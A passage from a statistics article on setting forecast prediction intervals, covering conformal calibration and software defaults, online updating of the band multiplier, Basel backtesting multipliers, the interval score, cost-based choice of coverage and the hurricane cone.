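| US inflation, monthly | 471 | 61 | 258 |
| US unemployment, monthly | 517 | 64 | 212 |
| European electricity load | 7,333 | 377 | 1,748 |
| S&P 500 returns, daily | 6,216 | 338 | 17 |

The formula seems to be a better guide to how the window grows. Across 93 series from the M4 competition, the chosen window grew roughly like T^0.61, after adjusting for differences between yearly, monthly and other data. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent was 0.42 to 0.81, which includes the formula's 2/3.

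For S&P 500 returns, the shortest window Halkiewicz tried was 17, and a shorter one might have done better. He attributes the advantage of short windows to strong dependence between successive errors, but in his formula more dependence raises A and makes the best window longer. A simpler explanation is that the size of stock market errors changes quickly, so old errors soon become useless.

Halkiewicz compared bands based on recent errors with bands based on the full history, using six series, two forecasting models and three horizons. The bands based on recent errors scored better in 31 of the 36 comparisons, by a median of 12.3%. The five in which they scored worse were all for inflation or unemployment one step ahead. For WIG20, a Polish stock index, the two bands had almost the same average width and coverage, but outcomes that missed the band based on recent errors landed about half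 as far outside it, evidently because that band was wider when errors were large.

Coverage was within 2 percentage points of 90% for every series at one and five steps ahead. At 22 steps, it was that close for only half of the series, and coverage for unemployment was about 81%. Ranking recent errors can't help much if new forecast errors are larger than any in the window.

His stock market bands covered 88.3% to 89.0% of outcomes one step ahead, and the rank argument explains most of the shortfall from 90%. He used the plain 90th percentile of the 17 errors, which is the 16th smallest, so the expected coverage is 16/18, or 88.9%.

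### How many past errors does the software use?

Forecasting software often sets bands from past errors automatically, sometimes from very few. In *pyconformal*, Manokhin (2026) compared his own package of that name with statsforecast, an open-source forecasting library. He used both to set 90% bands for the daily flow of the Saugeen River, up to seven days ahead from each of 1,500 successive dates. He ran statsforecast with its default of two past errors at each horizon and again with ten, while his own package used every error known at the time.

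He ran the test with two kinds of central forecast and gives the widths only for a no-change forecast.

| Past errors per horizon | Coverage, exponential smoothing | Coverage, no-change forecast | Median width, no-change forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (statsforecast default) | 63.4% | 66.0% | 10.7 |
| 10 (statsforecast) | 79.5% | 79.2% | 29.0 |
| All known errors (pyconformal) | 90.0% | 91.3% | 74.8 |

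The widths are in the units of the river's flow. The band that worked was seven times as wide as the default one, even though both packages used the same central forecasts.

Manokhin wrote the winning package, which is a reason for caution, but the rank argument leads to much the same result. Using the larger of two past errors gives coverage of at most 2/3. statsforecast takes a point 90% of the way from the smaller error to the larger, which lowers coverage to about 63%. With ten errors, the same calculation gives about 83%, slightly more than the river bands achieved. The gap therefore comes partly from the formula, which leaves out the n + 1 correction, and partly from the number of errors.

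Using all the past errors instead of ten multiplied the median width by 2.6 for the river, compared with 1.4 for daily US births and 1.3 for electricity demand in Victoria, Australia, where coverage rose from 81–82% to about 91%. The river probably has more extreme errors because of occasional floods, and a set of ten errors often doesn't include a flood.

Manokhin also audited 13 software packages and found about 30 faults, though the basic conformal routines of the main libraries worked correctly. One package calculated two valid bands for each forecast and returned the narrower one. On five public datasets, the two methods separately covered 90.6% and 91.3% of outcomes, but picking the narrower band each time lowered coverage to 87.2%. A forecaster who calibrates several bands and publishes whichever looks best each time has the same problem.

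### Updating k as outcomes arrive

Another way to deal with change is to adjust k after every outcome. The rule is to raise k after a miss and lower it after a hit:

new k = old k + step × (miss − α)

where "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the band and 0 if it fell inside. With a step of 0.1 and a 90% target, a miss adds 0.09 and a hit subtracts 0.01. One miss cancels out nine hits, so k stays level only if the band misses one time in ten.

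Adding up all the changes shows why the rule works. After T outcomes,

final k − starting k = step × (number of misses − αT)

Suppose k starts at 1.65 and stands at 2.05 after 100 months. The rise of 0.40 means there were 0.40/0.1 = 4 more misses than the planned ten. The miss rate can't stay far from 10% indefinitely, because k would have to keep rising or falling. Once the band is wider than the largest error, every outcome is a hit and k falls, and once k is below zero, every outcome is a miss and k rises. In *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023) use this argument to prove that the long-run miss rate converges to α for any sequence of outcomes, as long as the errors have an upper limit, which the forecaster doesn't need to know.

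The formula also gives the number of extra misses needed for k to adapt when the errors change. Suppose errors are normal and their σ doubles while the company still uses the old one. To restore 90% coverage, k has to rise from 1.645 to 3.29, which takes about 16 more misses than planned. With monthly outcomes, k would have reached only about 2.5 on average after four years. Raising the step to 0.5 cuts the extra misses to about three, but every miss then adds 0.45 to k, so the band's width swings a lot even when σ is constant. The rule is much more useful for daily or hourly forecasts than for monthly ones.

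Gibbs and Candès introduced this kind of updating, but they adjust the target miss rate instead of k. After a miss, their method lowers that rate slightly and reads a wider band off the ranked list of past errors. After a hit, it raises the rate slightly. With their step of 0.005 and a 90% coverage target, a miss lowers the rate by 0.45 percentage points and a hit raises it by 0.05.

Their guarantee also holds for any sequence of outcomes, but it is loose. With those settings, the measured miss rate after T days must be within 181/T of 10%. That allows a gap of 18 percentage points after 1,000 days, and narrowing it to one point takes about 72 years of trading days. Actual performance was much better. They set 90% bands for the daily volatility of 12 stocks and found that the method worked well on all of them. They show four for which fixed bands clearly failed, including Fannie Mae, the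 US mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. Over any two-year stretch, the updated bands' coverage varied no more than chance would explain.

The working miss rate can fall below zero after a run of misses, which makes the band infinitely wide. Two software packages that Manokhin tested prevent this by keeping the rate within limits, but the guarantee depends on every miss lowering the rate by the full amount. On three sequences with drifting errors, bands from one of these packages missed 14%, 20% and 33% of outcomes instead of 10%. Without the limits, the method missed 10.1%.

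Neither version guarantees coverage on any particular date. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the usual conformal one because it holds only on average over the stream of data. A forecaster who publishes an infinitely wide band nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time has 90% long-run coverage. Wang and Girolimetto (2026), in *conformalForecast*, note that long-run coverage doesn't imply the right coverage in every stretch of time or over a whole path.

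Longer horizons slow the updating, because the company publishes eleven more bands before a twelve-month forecast comes due. Wang and Girolimetto note that nobody has established a long-run guarantee for Gibbs and Candès' method beyond one step ahead. Updating the band's size directly does have a long-run guarantee, but the guarantee takes longer to come into effect as the horizon grows.

They tested five methods on electricity prices in New South Wales in April 2026, with 90% bands for 15 to 60 minutes ahead. The table shows averages over the four horizons.

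| How the method sets the band | Coverage | Average width (Australian dollars per MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked past errors | 90.5% | 53.0 |
| Ranked past errors, with more weight on recent ones | 90.5% | 59.4 |
| Updating the target miss rate | 89.9% | 55.9 |
| Updating the band's size, with a forecast of the next error | 89.0% | 52.8 |
| The same, with a model of how errors carry over between horizons | 88.9% | 47.2 |

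All five methods came close to 90% coverage, though coverage over 100 outcomes at a time varied considerably. The last method had the narrowest bands, but simply ranking past errors had the best interval score. The test covered a single month in one state, and updating has little chance to help in a month without a lasting change.

Updating can work better when the forecaster also predicts the errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on official four-week-ahead forecasts of Covid-19 deaths in California, whose 80% bands missed eight times in ten weeks during the winter wave of 2020–21. Their full method, which keeps a running total of misses and uses forecasts, cases and deaths from all 50 states to predict the next error, missed three times in those weeks. Other states had already had similar misses, so the method could widen the band before California's own errors showed the problem.

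### A multiplier set by regulators

Bank regulators also raise a multiplier after too many misses, but theirs applies to capital, the money a bank must hold against losses. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standards for banks, requires a daily value-at-risk forecast at the 99% level. The bank counts its breaches over the past 250 trading days twice, once using its actual losses and once using the losses it would have made with unchanged positions, and takes the larger count. A day with missing data counts as a breach. In the version in force since January 2023, the count determines the multiplier as follows.

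| Breaches in 250 days | Capital multiplier | Increase over 1.50 | Increase needed if losses are normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 1.50 | | |
| 5 | 1.70 | 13% | 13% |
| 6 | 1.76 | 17% | 18% |
| 7 | 1.83 | 22% | 22% |
| 8 | 1.88 | 25% | 26% |
| 9 | 1.92 | 28% | 29% |
| 10 or more | 2.00 | 33% | 33% |

The last column shows how closely the scale follows the normal curve. Five breaches in 250 days is a rate of 2%, and normally distributed losses exceed 2.05 standard deviations on 2% of days. The forecast should have been at 2.33 standard deviations, which is 13% higher. If losses have fat tails, the correct increase is usually larger.

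An accurate model should produce 2.5 breaches a year on average. If breaches are independent, an accurate model has about an 11% chance of producing five or more, and a model with three times the planned breach rate has about a 13% chance of producing four or fewer. SAMA's *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*, from the Saudi central bank's rulebook, explains that the Committee rejected a single cut-off because none makes it rare both to reject accurate models and to accept inaccurate ones. With a graded multiplier, a bank with an accurate model and some bad luck gets only a small increase in its multiplier.

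Unlike online updating, the multiplier leaves the loss forecast unchanged, so a bank that holds the extra capital but doesn't fix its model will go on breaching just as often. A companion chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* bases the capital requirement on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of occasions, rather than on the 99% loss forecast. The multiplier never falls below 1.50, so a bank whose forecasts are far too cautious gets no reduction. The rule counts breaches regardless of timing, so ten in a row have the same effect as ten spread over the year, though a test for clustered misses would tell them apart.

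## How much width is extra coverage worth?

Conformal calibration and the other ways of setting k from past errors need a coverage target, such as 90%, but they can't show whether 90% is better than 80% or 95%. The best target depends on how much wider bands and misses each harm the people who use the forecasts.

### The interval score

Winkler combined width and misses in a single score in 1972. For a band with nominal coverage of 1 − α, the interval score is

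width + (2/α) × distance of the miss

and a lower score is better. The distance is zero when the outcome falls inside the band. For a 90% band, α is 0.1, so each unit of distance counts as much as 20 units of width. The company's 90% band runs from 93.4 to 106.6. It scores 13.2 if sales are 105, and 13.2 + 20 × 2 = 53.2 if sales are 108.6.

Unlike coverage, the score depends on how far an outcome falls outside its band. The online tutorial *Evaluating a prediction interval* gives an example with six bands, each 20,705 units wide, and a 95% target. Five outcomes fall inside and the sixth misses by 57 units, so coverage is only 83%. But the miss adds 40 × 57 = 2,280 to one of the six scores, which raises the average score by less than 2%.

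The factor 2/α makes the average score lowest when the band has the right coverage. The proof considers one edge at a time:

1. Move the upper edge up by a small step, d. The width grows by d whatever happens.
2. If the outcome is above the edge, the miss gets shorter by d, which saves (2/α) × d. Let q be the chance of this.
3. On average, the score changes by d − (2/α) × q × d.
4. The change is a reduction if q is more than α/2 and an increase if q is less. The best upper edge therefore has a chance of exactly α/2 of being exceeded.

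The same argument applies to the lower edge, so the total chance of a miss is α. If the band must be symmetric, moving both edges at once gives the same total.

For normal errors and a band of ±kσ, the average score in units of σ is

2k + (4/α) × [φ(k) − k(1 − Φ(k))]

where the part in square brackets is the average distance beyond one edge, counting outcomes that don't pass it as zero. The table shows the result for α = 0.1.

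| k | Coverage | Width | Average penalty for misses | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.3% | 2.00 | 3.33 | 5.33 |
| 1.35 | 82.3% | 2.70 | 1.64 | 4.34 |
| 1.645 | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.84 | 4.13 |
| 2 | 95.4% | 4.00 | 0.34 | 4.34 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 6.00 | 0.02 | 6.02 |

The score hardly changes near its minimum. Any multiplier from 1.35 to 2 scores within about 5% of the best, although coverage ranges from 82% to 95%. Getting 87% coverage instead of an intended 90% therefore makes very little difference to the score.

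Large errors in width raise the score more when the band is too narrow than when it is too wide. A band that is one σ too narrow on each side, at k = 0.645, scores 7.56, while one that is one σ too wide scores 5.34. Each unit added to k raises the score by at most 2, whereas the penalty for misses can grow much faster as the band narrows. A forecaster who is unsure of σ should therefore lean towards a wider band. If the true σ is equally likely to be half the estimate or one and a half times the estimate, the best multiplier for α = 0.1 is about 1.92 instead of 1.645.

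The interval score also helps compare bands with the same coverage. In the earlier example, using a larger k in calm months and a smaller one in turbulent months kept overall coverage at 90% and cut the average width from 8.2 to 7.7, but it worsened the average interval score from 10.3 to 10.9. When outcomes in turbulent months miss the band, they fall far outside it, and the penalties for these misses add more to the score than the narrower bands subtract.

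### What the score rewards

With skewed errors, the narrowest band for a given coverage doesn't have the best score. The table uses the exponential errors from the sales example, with σ = 4 and a 95% target.

| Band | Width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|
| 92 to 108 (symmetric, k = 2) | 16.0 | 24.0 |
| 96 to 108 (narrowest) | 12.0 | 20.0 |
| 96.1 to 110.8 (2.5% of outcomes outside each edge) | 14.7 | 18.7 |

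Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, proved that for the distributions that matter in practice, no scoring rule always gives its best average score to the narrowest band with the required coverage. Some rules do always give their best average score to the band with the required coverage and equal chances of a miss on each side. The interval score is essentially the only one of these that treats misses above and below alike and doesn't change when the band and the outcome shift by the same amount. Several forecasting contests, including the M4 and M5 competitions, have used versions of it to rank entries.

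Seeking the narrowest calibrated band, as forecasters usually do, is therefore slightly different from minimizing the interval score. The two give the same band when errors are normal, or otherwise symmetric with a single peak. When errors are skewed, the forecaster has to choose between the narrowest band and one with equal chances of a miss on each side, which is easier to test.

### Choosing k from costs

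The interval score becomes a cost calculation if width and misses have prices. Suppose each unit of width costs the company $1 a month, because it keeps stock and staff ready for any level of sales in the band. Each unit of sales outside the band costs $20 in rush orders or wasted stock. Call these prices c and p. Moving both edges out by a small step d adds 2cd to the cost and saves pd whenever the outcome is a miss. The two balance when the chance of a miss is

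2c/p

which here is 2/20, or 10%. The table gives the best band for other price ratios if errors are normal.

| Cost of a miss, per unit of distance, relative to width | Best miss rate | Best coverage | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 20% | 80% | 1.28 |
| 20 | 10% | 90% | 1.645 |
| 40 | 5% | 95% | 1.96 |
| 200 | 1% | 99% | 2.58 |

If the ratio is 2 or less, no band is worth its width.

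Few companies know their costs precisely, but a rough estimate is usually good enough because the cost curve is so flat. If the true ratio is 20 and the company guesses 40, it pays about 4% more than necessary. If it guesses 10, it pays about 8% more. Being off by a factor of ten would matter much more.

Many decisions need only one edge of the band. Granger worked out the best single forecast when errors in the two directions have different costs, and Clements (2017) goes through the derivation in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*. In one of Granger's examples, a bank chooses a computer to handle its accounts. A computer that is too large wastes money, one that is too small can't do the work, and there is no reason to expect the two mistakes to cost the same.

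If each unit of unmet demand costs $9 and each unsold unit costs $1, the company should stock enough to have a 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, chance of meeting demand. With normal errors, that is 100 + 1.28 × 4, or about 105 units, which is the upper edge of an 80% band. The lower edge doesn't affect the decision. Clements also describes later work on errors whose σ changes over time. If the costs scale with the size of the error and the shape of the distribution stays the same, the best adjustment is the current σ times a constant that depends on the costs and the shape.

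### When every miss costs the same

Some misses cost a fixed amount however large they are, such as a penalty clause in a contract. Let L be the loss per miss. With normal errors, the average cost of a band is

2ckσ + 2L × (1 − Φ(k))

and it is lowest when

φ(k) = cσ/L

The best k now depends on σ. The table uses c = $1 and L = $40.

| σ | Best k | Width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.04 | 8.2 | 96% |
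| 4 | 1.66 | 13.3 | 90% |
| 8 | 1.18 | 18.8 | 76% |
| 12 | 0.76 | 18.1 | 55% |
| 15 | 0.35 | 10.6 | 28% |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

As σ grows, the band gets wider, then narrower, and finally disappears. The bell curve is never higher than 0.399, so the equation has no solution once σ exceeds 0.399 × L/c, which is just under 16 here. At σ = 16, a 95% band would cost about $63 a month in width and save only $38 in losses, so the company does better to pay the $40 every month.

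That may be a sensible business decision, but it gives the most uncertain forecast a band of zero width, which a reader would take for complete confidence. Casella, Hwang and Robert (1993) studied a similar problem in *A Paradox in Decision-Theoretic Interval Estimation*. They warn that a loss that adds an interval's size to its coverage can lead to paradoxical results, and they propose a different kind of loss. The interval score avoids the problem because doubling σ doubles both the width and the typical distance of a miss, which leaves the best k unchanged.

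### A university's reserves

Landon and Singpurwalla (2007), in *Choosing a Coverage Probability for Prediction Intervals*, argue that forecasters should choose coverage by weighing costs instead of following convention. Their example is a university that has to predict how many first-year students will return. The university must set aside large reserves if the band is wide, and risks a wrong budget if it is narrow.

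Their forecast is normal, with a mean of 2,140 students and a variance of 396, so σ is about 20. They set the penalty for width at its square root. The penalty for a miss is the squared distance divided by 40 if too many students return, or by 10 if too few do. The total penalty is lowest for a band 62 students wide, which has 88% coverage. They conclude that the conventional 95% and 99% bands would be less useful.

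By the same formulas, however, the 95% band costs only about 3% more than the best one, while the 99% band costs about 15% more. The example is therefore a stronger argument against 99% than against 95%. The band is also symmetric, although a shortfall costs four times as much as an equally large surplus. A band from 35 students below the forecast to 22 above would be narrower and cost about 3% less.

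Landon and Singpurwalla say the penalties in their example are illustrative, and the best coverage depends on them. If σ doubled, the best coverage would rise from 88% to about 96%, because the penalty for a miss grows with the square of its distance while each extra unit of width adds a smaller penalty. If every miss carried the same penalty, a larger σ would lower the best coverage. Landon and Singpurwalla accept that a forecaster might have to use a different coverage level for every forecast, which they call the price of coherence. I think that is too much to accept in a published series of forecasts, since readers would have to check the label each time.

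### 50%, 90% or 95%?

Most published advice on coverage doesn't start from costs. In *Can We Improve the Perceived Quality of Economic Forecasts?*, Granger (1996) recommended 50% bands instead of 95% ones. According to Landon and Singpurwalla, he observed that academic writers concentrate almost entirely on 95% intervals, which he found embarrassingly wide, while practical forecasters seem to prefer 50%. Chatfield prefers 90%, or perhaps 80%, as a compromise that avoids problems in the tails. He also wants forecasters to state next to the band that they assume the future will be like the past and errors are roughly symmetric.

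Under the cost rule, a 50% band suits a user for whom a unit of miss is four times as bad as a unit of width, and a 95% band suits one for whom it is 40 times as bad. A planner who can adjust easily might reasonably choose a 50% band, while a hospital that could run out of blood would need coverage closer to 95%, or higher.

With multipliers from the normal table, 50% bands are more sensitive to fat tails than 90% or 95% bands, although Granger's other argument for them was that they are less sensitive to outliers and wrong assumptions. Even when σ is known, a ±0.67σ band meant to cover 50% of outcomes covers 67.3% for the t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and 66.4% for the mixture of calm and turbulent months. For both distributions, the 90% and 95% bands stay within about 4 points of their targets.

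The band Chatfield prefers is also easier to check. Assuming normal errors, the table shows how many independent outcomes it takes with each band to detect a slightly wrong σ as reliably as 100 outcomes do with a 90% band.

| Nominal coverage | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 174 |
| 80% | 101 |
| 90% | 100 |
| 95% | 116 |
| 99% | 228 |

With a 50% band, a small error in σ changes the number of misses only slightly compared with that number's random variation. With a 99% band, misses are too rare to give a useful count.

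Granger's argument works better for bands based on ranked errors, which don't use a standard deviation that outliers can inflate. A 50% band depends only on the middle of the ranking, which a short record describes fairly well, while a 95% band depends on the few largest errors.

People's judgement can be poorly calibrated for 50% bands as well as wider ones. Alpert and Raiffa asked people for ranges that had an even chance of containing the true value, and twice as many values fell outside as inside, for a coverage of about 33%, according to *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025). In the same research, 98% ranges missed 42% of the time. If errors were normal, the 50% ranges would have to be about 1.6 times as wide and the 98% ranges about 2.9 times as wide, so no single widening factor would fix both. Correction is also difficult because,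 according to the blog post, people who know that their ranges tend to be too narrow may already have widened them.

### What readers prefer

Readers sometimes prefer a narrow band to a wider one that is more likely to be right. In Yaniv and Foster's 1995 paper, *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, participants in three studies ranked estimates of unknown quantities. One question gave two estimates for the number of countries in the United Nations in 1987, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300". The researchers told participants that the correct answer was 159, and 90% of them still preferred the first estimate, which was wrong.

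The interval score, where lower is better, can also favor the first estimate, as the participants did. That estimate is 10 wide and misses by 9, so at the 90% level it scores 10 + 20 × 9 = 190. The second contains the answer, so its score is just its width, 250. At the 95% level the first scores 370, which is worse than the second. The two scores are equal at a nominal coverage of 92.5%, so the participants behaved as if a unit of miss was less bad than about 27 units of width. But this is one question with an extreme alternative, and nobody had to act on the answer. People who had to hire interpreters for every delegation might choose differently.

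Yaniv and Foster explain the preference as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. A very wide estimate is likely to be right but gives the listener little information. They also point out that forecasters get credit for an informative estimate immediately, but get credit for accuracy only once the outcome is known. This gives forecasters a reason to publish narrow bands, whatever their readers need.

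In Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, the researchers looked at how people produce estimates. They gave 42 general-knowledge questions to three groups of about 44 people:

- The first group answered as if a friend had asked in casual conversation, and chose how precise to be from several scales.
- The second gave ranges that they were 95% sure contained the answer.
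- The third gave a best guess with a plus-or-minus error.

The ranges contained the right answer 55%, 43% and 45% of the time. The group aiming for 95% did no better than the others, and its ranges weren't significantly wider. Its members would typically have needed ranges 17 times as wide to reach 95%. Wider ranges still went with larger errors (correlations of 0.71 to 0.82). People's ranges were therefore a useful guide to which estimates were more uncertain, even though their stated coverage was wrong.

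A more recent essay, co-written by Matthew Mandelkern, uses the same trade-off to question whether narrow ranges show overconfidence, since people may be trying to be informative. This might excuse the person giving the range, but it doesn't help a reader who takes "95%" literally. A forecaster with a record of past errors should set the coverage from that record and use judgement only for the target.

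### The US hurricane cone

The US hurricane cone shows that forecasters have room to choose a different target. Each of its circles contains two-thirds of the National Hurricane Center's track errors from the previous five years. When the cone first appeared in 2002, the radius of each circle was the average error over the previous ten years. The two-thirds rule replaced this in 2007 (National Hurricane Center, 2026). The 2026 radii, in nautical miles, are as follows.

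| Hours ahead | Atlantic | Eastern and central North Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25 | 25 |
| 24 | 39 | 37 |
| 48 | 62 | 56 |
| 72 | 95 | 78 |
| 96 | 134 | 106 |
| 120 | 200 | 138 |

Under the cost rule, two-thirds coverage suits a user for whom a mile of miss is about six times as bad as a mile of extra width. That ratio seems low for deciding whether to prepare for a hurricane, although the cone covers only the position of the storm's centre, and the same map also shows official watches and warnings. The National Hurricane Center is more cautious about flooding from storm surge. Its surge map shows water heights that have only a 10% chance of being exceeded. This limit is one-sided because only water higher than expected does harm.

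For the 2026 season the centre introduced an experimental cone alongside the existing one. It raises the target from 67% to 90% and replaces the circles with ellipses. Unlike a circle, an ellipse can separate errors in the storm's speed, which put it ahead of or behind the forecast position, from errors in its direction, which put it to the left or right. According to the National Weather Service's *Soliciting Comments on the Experimental Tropical Cyclone Track and Error Cone Graphics* (2026), the aim is to reflect the errors at each forecast time more accurately.

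The higher target could make the cone much larger. If the two kinds of error were independent and normal with the same σ, the chance of the storm's centre falling within kσ of the forecast position would be

1 − e^(−k²/2)

A two-thirds circle then needs k = 1.48 and a 90% circle needs k = 2.15, so the radius grows by about 45%. In the Atlantic, the radius would rise from 95 to about 138 nautical miles at 72 hours and from 200 to about 290 at 120 hours. With ellipses, the increase would be smaller in the direction where errors are smaller.

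The centre expects each ellipse to contain the storm's centre 90% of the time, and says that the axes are "based on" the 90th percentile of each kind of error. If those percentiles were used directly as the axes and the errors were normal, each axis would extend 1.645σ on either side of the forecast, and by the formula above the ellipse would contain only 74% of outcomes. A storm can be within both limits and still be outside the ellipse, because the ellipse leaves out the corners, where both errors are large. To reach 90%, the axes would have to be about 30% longer. The centre may have made such an adjustment, and counting the past storms that fell inside their ellipses would show whether it did.

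The cone's coverage also differs from that of the circles or ellipses that form it. A storm that follows the forecast track but arrives a day late can be outside the ellipse for that time and still inside the cone. But a storm is less likely to stay inside at every forecast time than at a single one.

The public announcements of the experiment report no test of the new cone's coverage or of how well people understand it. The Weather Service invited comments through a survey until November 30, 2026. Comments can show whether people like the cone, but Yaniv and Foster's results suggest they may prefer a narrower one for reasons unrelated to safety. The centre could test coverage on past seasons by building each year's ellipses from the five years before it. One season would be a weak test because successive forecasts for the same storm share much of their error.
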